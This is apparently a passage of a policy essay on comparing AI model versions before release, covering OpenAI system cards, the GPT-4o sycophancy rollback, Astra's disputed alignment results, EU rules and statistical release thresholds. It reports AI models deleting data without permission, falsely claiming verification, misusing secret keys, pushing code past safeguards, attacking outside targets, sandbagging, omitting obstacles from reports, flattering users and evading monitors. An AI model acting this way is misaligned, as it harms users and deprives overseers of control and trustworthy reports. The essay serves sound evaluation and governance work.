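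The second problem is that judges often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and a new version may write less of it, or write reasoning that has less to do with what it does. If each version falsely claims to have run the tests in 100 of 10,000 runs, but the reasoning reveals this in 80 of the old version's cases and only 40 of the new version's, the judge will wrongly report that deception has halved. This is the same kind of error as a judge missing more cases in one version than in the other, but it is harder to correct, because people who label the traces have to rely on the same reasoning.

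The best protection is evidence the model doesn't write. The log of tool calls shows whether an agent ran the tests, and the state of the files afterwards shows what it changed. The developer can check an agent's claims against these records equally well for both versions, however little their reasoning reveals. Some behaviour, such as concealing uncertainty, leaves no record of this kind. In that case, the developer can judge both versions' traces twice, once with the reasoning visible and once with it hidden. If the new version looks more honest only when the judge can read its reasoning, the improvement may be in its reasoning rather than its behaviour.

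A tester can also measure how informative the reasoning is. One method is to add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B, and find the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. The tester knows the hint influenced these answers, so the share in which the reasoning mentions it shows how often the model discloses that influence. If that share falls from 60% for the old version to 30% for the new one, any comparison that depends on reading their reasoning will make the new version look better than it is.

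## How comparisons have figured in release decisions

After comparing a candidate model with its predecessor, a developer can release it, change it or hold it back. Outsiders can see which the developer chose, and often what the comparison found, but they rarely learn whether the comparison determined the choice. The fullest public evidence comes from OpenAI. Since April 2026, its system cards, which report a model's safety tests at release, have compared old and new models on the same replayed coding work. OpenAI has also explained, at least partly, why it withdrew one model and shelved another.

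### GPT-4o: good test results and uneasy testers

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

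The new version had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, the small group of users who got it seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked the staff to look for sycophancy in particular, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although avoiding it is part of the company's own specification for its models.

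The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against the impressions of a few testers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". Developers rarely state so plainly that a comparison between versions decided a release.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI had added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests measure the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on such a test, even if it does so by flattering users. OpenAI also suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but together they may have weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

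On the Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Until then, OpenAI had used tests for such problems mostly to track progress, and the results had not directly blocked a launch. It did not say how much worse than its predecessor a model would have to be for OpenAI to block it.

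### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: released despite more misbehaviour

A year later, OpenAI had a comparison that could find such problems before release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its staff. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continued from the same prefixes with simulated tools, and a judge model rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

In the comparison, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories. OpenAI sorted the flagged runs into recurring patterns and found that GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this behaviour was low severity. Both models reached severity level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

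OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The company presented the replay as additional evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave severely inside the company, and warned that the result did not directly measure safety for outside users. OpenAI seems to have accepted the rise in minor faults because the rate of severe ones had not changed. Its description supports that reading, but the company does not claim that the comparison decided the release.

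This reasoning depends on the judge recognising severe cases. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as level 3, the judge gave that rating or higher 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the descriptions of each kind of misbehaviour from the judge's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. The judge still rated 95% of the severe cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so a new kind of severe misbehaviour could have ended up among the milder flags, which had increased. The company said it was working on ways to send unusual lower-rated cases to a reviewer.

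The same card contains an apparent regression that turned out to be a fault in the test. On a set of difficult prompts about hate, the share of acceptable replies fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, dated 9 July 2026, describes a more serious change. In a similar replay, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three new models, took level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI defines level 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one case during internal use, a user approved deleting three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others and later admitted that unsaved work might be lost. In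 another, it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not.

OpenAI had also monitored Sol while its staff were using it, and saw increases of similar size. This is some evidence that a replay can forecast how a coding agent will behave, which the experiments on GPT-5.5 had left open. However, OpenAI describes the match only in general terms. The company suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts was part of the cause. It released the model anyway, noting that the absolute rates remained low, and advised users to supervise its coding work, particularly on long tasks.

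OpenAI treated the forecasts for ChatGPT the same way. The replay predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI concluded that the model still met its safety bar and that the rise did not materially change the overall risk. The replay also predicted about 30% fewer cases of the model misrepresenting its work. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for the number of behaviours it tested, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

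In both releases, the level of a behaviour seems to have mattered more than its change since the last version. That is defensible if someone also considers how many cases a low rate produces in daily use. In a later, larger replay, about one in 740 of Sol's tasks received a flag at level 3 or above.

In *GPT-5.6*, a review of the card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Sol was too willing to override users' restrictions and had a problem with lying. He added that Micah Carroll of OpenAI also found the results on coding agents concerning. According to Mowshowitz, only people approved by the White House could use the model at the time. The gradual start is therefore not evidence that the replay delayed the release.

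Tests on fixed prompts show a similar pattern. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant compares it with GPT-5.3 Instant using an exact McNemar test. The share of acceptable replies fell from 86.7% to 70.3% on prompts about gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% on sexual content, and both drops were statistically significant. The drop on hate, from 90.4% to 82.7%, was not, which suggests that the test had too few prompts to detect even fairly large changes. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse on gore than its predecessor, at 70.8% compared with 80.0%. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT places extra limits on such content for users it classifies as under 18, so a safeguard outside the model covered part of the regression.

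### GPT-6 Astra: half as many severe flags

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* recounts that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. In a post on the preparations for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including part of Astra's. It used the time to isolate its training systems better and to strengthen its alignment training and thresholds.

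OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, which the company had replayed with both models. The judge flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) at level 3 or above and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), a drop of 53%. Neither model received a level-4 flag. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. In one category, searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys, the judge flagged Astra more often than Sol.

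The drop in severe flags is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks drew a flag for both models, but McNemar's test gives a statistic of at least (73 − 34)² ÷ (73 + 34) = 14.2, and any overlap would make it larger. If the two models were equally prone to severe misbehaviour, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 comparisons. The size of the drop is less certain, because counts this small are consistent with a drop of anywhere from about 30% to about 70%.

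Astra's remaining severe flags were for the same kind of overreach as Sol's. In one run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without authorisation. In another, it edited a deployment script to get unreviewed code past a safeguard.

OpenAI comes closer here than in the earlier cards to giving the comparison as a reason for release. It acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did, which makes the model harder to monitor. It then says that its alignment tests, in which Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol, "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". The comparison thus helped to justify releasing a model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI also relied on other measures, extending its monitoring to all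 outside use of Astra that involves tools and strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions.

### The dispute over Astra's alignment

OpenAI announced that Astra was better aligned than Sol. Critics replied that the comparison did not establish this, and much of their case concerns evaluation awareness. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This difference alone could have reduced Astra's flags, so OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test. Astra then had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, a slightly larger drop than in the original comparison.

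That check can't rule out runs in which Astra recognised a test without writing that it had. The critics consider such runs plausible because Astra can solve much harder problems without written reasoning than earlier models could.

The judge may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, because Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the judge caught 90% of Sol's severe cases, Sol really had about 81. Missed cases would explain the whole difference only if Astra also had about 81 and the judge caught just 42% of them. That seems unlikely for actions such as deleting files or copying keys, which also appear in the log of tool calls. It is more plausible for deception, where the judge has less evidence besides the reasoning.

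The critics also noticed where Astra had improved most. The table shows some of the card's comparisons.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target outside a very hard hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work, without OpenAI's policy on asking for confirmation | 18.8% | 3.4% |
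| The same, with the policy that users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Receives a severe flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The behaviour disappeared in the first test, which uses problems like those the agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. In the office tasks with the default policy and in the replay, Astra's rate was still a third to a half of Sol's. The critics think this suggests that OpenAI trained away the known fault but left the underlying tendency in place.

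OpenAI says that it did not build training exercises to target this test or to reproduce the incident. Its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and the company wanted to see whether the effect carried over to this test. It also wrote several of the other tests, including the one with warnings, after it finished training Astra. Another possible explanation for the pattern in the table is that training removed the clear violations first, which could easily happen even if nobody had aimed it at a particular incident. An attack on a server outside the task is clearly off limits, whereas in everyday work it is often unclear what the user has permitted.

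The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI found that Astra was more likely to carry out such attacks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. AISI cautions that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the result would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

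The testing group Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo remained cautious about such low rates because the testing had lasted only three days and 41.1% of Astra's runs at one high effort setting included mentions of being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

Doubts also came from inside OpenAI. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring there, as being very worried that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety-related tasks it didn't like. If he is right, OpenAI may have underestimated some of the model's abilities, including how well it can escape monitoring.

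OpenAI revised the alignment part of the card on 9 September, six days after the release. It added that a test without failures does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring when interpreting the results. The launch-day summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), had claimed better alignment without this qualification. OpenAI did not describe the revision as a reply to its critics, but in it the company accepts part of their argument.

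The replay is fairly strong evidence for a narrow claim. In the kind of coding work that OpenAI's staff do, Astra probably takes fewer of the severe actions that a judge can recognise. The claim that Astra is "better aligned" is much broader and would need support from situations unlike that work, where AISI's result suggests the opposite.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back after internal tests

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, partly explained the decision, telling the newspaper that the model had improved in some areas but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on communicating its actions. The Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên carries a similar statement from her in *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, its version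 of a report by the news agency AFP.

Other outlets have relayed more details from the Journal's report. According to Mint, the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done. Asianet Newsable adds that the model did worse than earlier versions on key safety measures, and that OpenAI will keep the underlying model for further training.

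Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The company had suspected a link between the two in GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra persistence would probably raise benchmark scores, since an agent that keeps trying solves more tasks.

Of these cases, this one offers the best evidence that tests of behaviour stopped a release, because the executive responsible for safety gave them as the reason. It is less clear that a comparison between versions stopped it, because the "bar" could be a fixed limit for every model, however its predecessor behaved. Neither Jain's statement nor these press reports give rates on those tests for GPT-6.1 Astra or any earlier model.

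Other events may also have influenced the decision. On 25 September, OpenAI had reported that an agent in training had got round the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. The company then stopped training and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. According to Mint, the agent ran on a different model, but OpenAI still had more reason to be cautious.

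### GPT-6.2 Astra: adjusted and released

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

According to the system card, which thezvi quotes at length, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

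In an invented example, an agent has to run 90 tests, but 30 of them need a password it doesn't have. It runs the other 60 and reports that all the tests it ran have passed. The statement is true, but because it omits the 30 tests the agent didn't run, a user will probably think the program is ready.

OpenAI gave two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, one of which was the way the model communicated its actions. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that model's reports were less complete than GPT-6 Astra's. The problem may have been milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have counted only outright false statements against GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without rates for GPT-6.1 Astra.

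One comparison led to a change in the product. Both new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI says that, in response to this regression, it adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz writes that the adjustment solved only part of the problem.

He is also unimpressed by the similar alignment scores. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he thinks a model with the same scores as its predecessor has fallen behind. The new model's greater evaluation awareness makes its scores weaker evidence of alignment, but doesn't show that the model has become worse.

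### What the published record leaves out

OpenAI publishes its detailed comparisons in the system cards of models it releases. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, so the public knows much less about the tests that stopped its release than about the tests that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 passed. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell how often developers delay a model or send it back for more training because of a comparison. A developer may do this many times before a release without telling anyone.

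Comparing one card with the next is also risky, because the figures for the older model can change. The table shows how GPT-5.5's results on two tests changed between its April 2026 card and the July GPT-5.6 card. thezvi's *GPT 5.5* gives the April figure for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or website to take over an agent.

| Share of acceptable results | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol, July card |
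|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Prompt injection through connected services | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |

Figures for two models can be compared fairly only if they come from the same card. In the July card, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were tested in the same round, and their results differ by 0.6 points on violent wrongdoing and not at all on prompt injection. Comparing GPT-5.5's April figures with GPT-5.6 Sol's July figures would make the new model look 4.5 points worse on violent wrongdoing and 3.7 points better on prompt injection. OpenAI explains that it tests the latest version of each older model and that results vary somewhat between rounds.

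Changes in method can also make an earlier forecast impossible to check. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI writes that it had changed its replay software too much to fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after that model's release. It plans to make such checks possible for later models.

The choice of tasks can affect a published rate more than the model does. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports results for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model OpenAI is offering to selected security teams. On the test with planted targets, it stayed within bounds in 99.93% of runs, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-5.6 Cyber therefore went out of bounds in about 5.5% of runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of runs in the Astra card. These are different models, but OpenAI had also picked the hardest problems for the Astra card and set the reasoning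 effort to its maximum.

Developers also differ in how much they disclose. Mowshowitz regularly finds OpenAI's cards thinner than Anthropic's, and he wrote that the GPT-5.6 card lacked the kind of alignment assessment he would expect for an Anthropic model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 also includes a prompt-injection result for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mowshowitz used it to check OpenAI's own figure of 99.8%, which he considered far too high for a realistic test.

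Even when a card includes independent tests, the developer may publish only the new model's results. OpenAI's summary of AISI's work gave the share of runs in which Astra attacked outside targets, but no figure for its predecessor, Sol. Readers learned that Sol had done so less often only when AISI published its own findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release.

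## Writing a comparison into a release rule

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had exceeded a fixed limit or had only done worse than its predecessor. A rule written before anyone sees the results would remove that doubt. The rule would have to specify which old version to compare with, what to count and how large an increase to accept.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

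The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies one way to meet those duties. Its safety chapter applies only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers. The chapter names four systemic risks: loss of control over a model, large cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

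The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a limited comparison from every company that signs it. Before putting a model on the market, the company must write a report for the EU's AI Office describing the model's capabilities and propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) and "how these differ from other models they have made available on the market". A high-level description is enough. The chapter doesn't require the company to run the old and new versions on the same tasks, and it sets no limit on how much worse the new one may behave.

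The Code also offers an incentive to compare. A company can skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment and been judged acceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
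2. The new model's scores on short benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, are "lower than or equal to" those of the reference. The company can disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. There are no "known differences" in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk.

The exemption therefore depends on both scores and behaviour. Here, higher scores count against a model, because greater ability can mean greater risk. A new flagship model will normally score higher than its predecessor and so fail the second condition, which means the exemption is probably more useful for smaller or cheaper models.

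The third condition covers behaviour. Its obvious weakness is that a company will know of few differences if it never compared the two models' traces. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which partly guards against this, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly a company must search for differences in behaviour.

Companies also have to compare versions after release, at least implicitly. If a model's propensities change materially, for example through further training, the company must update its report, and it can hardly know whether a change is material without comparing the model before and after. When the change is deliberate, the company must finish updating the report before the changed model reaches the market. But the duty concerns systemic risks, so a change that made a chatbot flatter its users would matter only if it was relevant to a risk such as manipulation.

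### OpenAI's thresholds and safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, and describes the safeguards each requires. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Whether a model meets that description doesn't depend on what its predecessor could do.

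The framework does allow one kind of comparison, with competitors. According to the technology site The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall risk doesn't increase. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the sections on safeguards because they generally don't state a level of assurance, which makes the framework less of a commitment. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the text may soon change.

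OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and systemic risks under the EU's law. Like the EU's Code, it deals with severe harm, so it would not cover most of the regressions that trace comparison finds.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company manages risk in research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

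A comparison can be part of such an argument but can't replace it. Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one helps only if the old one was acceptably safe and the context hasn't changed. If customers give the new version ten times as many tasks, the same rate of deletions per task means ten times as many deleted files. If they also stop checking its work, each deletion may do more damage.

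### A rule with a margin of 1.5

A developer that wants a firm rule for one behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have run the tests, might release a new version only if it can show that the new version's rate is less than 1.5 times the old version's rate. The threshold is a choice, but it has some precedent, since OpenAI gives 1.5 as its example of a change large enough to matter in a risk assessment.

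"Show" means that the whole 95% interval for the ratio lies below 1.5. If both versions do the same number of runs and the behaviour is rare, the upper end of the interval is:

upper end = (new cases ÷ old cases) × e^(1.96 × √(1 ÷ new cases + 1 ÷ old cases))

With 40 cases each, the ratio is 1 and the interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.55. The new version fails, although it did exactly as well as the old one, because the test was too small to rule out an unacceptable increase. With 80 cases each, the interval is about 0.73 to 1.36, and the new version passes.

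If a rule blocked a release only when the new version was significantly worse, a small test would make it easier to pass. Suppose the old version had 4 cases and the new one 8. The interval would run from about 0.6 to 6.6, so the increase isn't significant and the new version would pass, even though its true rate might be six times as high. Under the 1.5 rule, the developer has to collect more evidence. Researchers use the same logic in drug trials to test whether a new treatment is "non-inferior" to an existing one.

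Passing reliably takes more than 80 cases. Even if the two versions have equal rates, their counts will vary by chance, so the new version will pass only about three times in four when each is expected to produce 80 cases. The table shows roughly how many cases a developer needs for an 80% chance of passing, and how many runs that takes if the old version misbehaves once in 1,000 runs.

| True rate of the new version | Expected old cases | Expected new cases | Runs of each version |
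|---|---|---|---|
| Half the old rate | 20 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Same as the old rate | 95 | 95 | 95,000 |
| 1.25 times the old rate | 425 | 530 | 425,000 |

A developer needs little evidence to confirm a real improvement, but much more to show that a small regression is within the limit. That seems right for a safety rule, because it requires the most evidence when the new version is close to the limit.

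Running both versions on the same tasks can narrow the interval. If 10 of the 40 flagged tasks were the same for both versions, the matched calculation would lower the upper end of the interval from 1.55 to 1.46, and the new version would pass.

False flags can let a bad version through because they pull the ratio towards 1. With 200 false flags for each version, 20 real cases from the old one and 40 from the new one would become 220 and 240, and the upper end of the ratio's confidence interval would be about 1.31. The rule would then approve a version that misbehaves twice as often as the old one, so the developer should apply the rule only to confirmed cases.

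A developer would also do better to reserve the rule for a few behaviours it could not defend releasing. If it tested 20 unrelated behaviours, each with an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, a new version identical to the old one would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 220 cases of each behaviour from each version.

### Behaviour too rare for a ratio

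Those few behaviours are likely to be severe, and severe behaviour is usually rare. OpenAI expects its replay to measure rates as low as one case in 200,000 messages. Two versions that both have that rate would each need about 19 million replies for an 80% chance of passing. That is roughly 15 times the number of conversations in OpenAI's study of replay.

If neither version produces a case, the developer can't calculate a ratio but still learns something about the rate. As Sheahan and Carroll note, a behaviour with a true rate of about 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. Finding no cases in a test of that size therefore makes higher rates unlikely. To show with the same confidence that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 replies with no cases.

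For the worst behaviour, a fixed limit makes more sense than a ratio. A developer could decide that one confirmed deletion of a customer database stops the release until someone finds the cause. This limit would apply even if the old version had once done the same, though that would be a reason to examine the old version too.

A developer can also test severe behaviour in situations designed to provoke it. If the old version misbehaves in half of these, a new version that misbehaves equally often has an 80% chance of passing the 1.5 rule with about 100 runs of each version. The result applies only to those situations, and a model may pass only because it behaves better when it detects a test.

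### Three uses for the same comparison

The most modest way to use a comparison in a release rule is as a reason to investigate rather than a hard limit. A difference found in a dozen traces can justify reading more of them, even if nobody had thought to test for it and no statistical test would confirm it. The danger is that the developer doesn't have to act, as when testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. A written answer to each concern would help. The EU's Code already requires companies to explain how they decided to proceed and to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable.

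A comparison has more force when it can block a release. The developer chooses the limit before it knows which product launch the limit will delay, so a bad result is harder to explain away. The 1.5 rule also states the level of assurance that AI Lab Watch found missing from OpenAI's framework, at least for one behaviour. But it protects only against behaviour that someone has listed and can count. It also gives the developer a reason to train the model until it passes that test, the kind of narrow fix that critics suspected in Astra. The rule therefore needs new test tasks for each release, which both the old and new versions must do.

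OpenAI acknowledges that its replay forecasts are occasionally far off, so a large predicted increase might be real or an artefact of the replay. Such an increase is a good reason to read the replayed conversations, but a weak basis for blocking a release automatically.

The comparison can also serve as a forecast. The developer publishes or registers the rates it expects, releases the new version to a small share of users, and compares the real rates with the forecast before expanding access. Only this use of the three shows whether the developer's tests predict anything. The EU's Code allows this, since it lists gradual expansion of access as a possible safeguard. It also requires the safety margin to account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company with a record of poor forecasts would need a wider margin.

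The main objection to a staged release is that users bear the harm while the developer collects the evidence. Suppose a service handles 10 million replies a day and gives 1% of them to the new version. Behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies will produce about ten cases a day, so the developer can collect 95 in ten days. Collecting 95 cases of behaviour that occurs once in a million replies will take more than two years. A staged release can catch common faults early, but it's a poor way to learn about faults that cause irreversible harm.

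The developer also has to decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the model. An alarm at 1.5 times the forecast would be too sensitive for OpenAI's replay. About half of its forecasts were off by at least that factor, so if the errors were equally likely in both directions, about a quarter of behaviours would set off the alarm. A threshold based on how much harm the developer can accept would be better. Because staff will watch the counts daily, they need a test that allows repeated checks, such as the betting test described earlier.

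These uses work best together. Most differences warrant only an investigation, a few behaviours need a firm limit, and forecasts are worth making for any behaviour common enough to check.

### Drift from one version to the next

A rule that compares each version only with the one before it can allow a slow decline, for example, if every update raises the rate of an unwanted behaviour by 20%.

| Version | Cases per 100,000 runs | Compared with the previous version | Compared with version 1 |
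|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 120 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 144 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 173 | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 207 | 1.2 | 2.07 |
| 6 | 249 | 1.2 | 2.49 |

With enough data, every version would pass the 1.5 rule, even though the sixth misbehaves about two and a half times as often as the first. A developer that releases several versions a year could reach the sixth in little more than a year.

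The remedy is to keep one version as a fixed reference. Version 4 would almost certainly fail a comparison with version 1. The EU's Code has a similar safeguard, which normally requires a safe reference model to have completed the full risk assessment. A model that used the exemption has skipped parts of that assessment, so it probably can't serve as the reference for the next model. If a reference later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the duties it skipped.

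However, a fixed reference can hide a recent decline. If version 2 had cut the rate from 100 to 40 and version 3 had raised it to 120, version 3's rate would be only 1.2 times the reference rate but three times that of the model it replaced. The developer should compare each new version with both the reference and the previous version, and require it to pass both comparisons.

The developer also has to rerun the reference in every comparison, since a model's figures can change between test rounds, as GPT-5.5's did. This means keeping a retired model usable. The reference also gradually becomes less useful as customers bring tasks that it can't do at all. When the developer has to choose a new reference, it should publish its reasons and run the old and new ones side by side once, so that the change doesn't reset the count.

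### What outside evaluators would need

An outsider who wants to repeat a comparison needs more than access to the new model:

- The old version has to be available with the system prompt, reasoning effort and safety filters that it had in the original test.
- The full traces from both versions allow the outsider to check the flagged cases and look for missed ones without paying for every run again.
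- The harness has to be the same, including its tools, time limits and any instructions written for one family of models.
- The judge's instructions and exact version are necessary because a different judge may produce a different ratio. A set of traces labelled by people would help if the developer has retired the judge.

The EU's Code provides part of this. Outside evaluators who test a model before release should get the system prompt, test sets and past results where appropriate, along with enough computing power to repeat runs. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far more than the three days Apollo had with Astra. After release, evaluators should get free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not train on their tests without permission, since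 doing so would spoil a later comparison.

The Code's list of what evaluators should receive doesn't include an earlier model, harness code or judge prompts. The duty to provide access after release ends when the company retires the model, which may be just when someone wants to compare it with a successor. Companies must keep descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years, but they don't have to keep the model or its full traces.

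The AI Office receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can show what a test looked like, but behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has about a one in 20 chance of appearing among five samples. The Office can ask for more, and would need to do so to check a difference between two versions.

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models creates a larger gap. A company that claims the exemption doesn't have to appoint outside evaluators or give them access after release, so the AI Office may be the only one outside the company that can check the comparison the exemption depends on. Requiring outside evaluators to repeat that one comparison would close the gap and cost much less than a full evaluation.

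Private conversations are harder to share, and WildChat is only a rough substitute. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, 95% of the rates forecast from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones, which is too imprecise to check a company's published rate to within a factor of 1.5. WildChat was somewhat better for ranking OpenAI's models on a given behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.57 between its rankings and those from real use. A developer could instead run an evaluator's code on its private conversations and return only the counts, but the evaluator would still have to trust the developer to use the right conversations and model versions.
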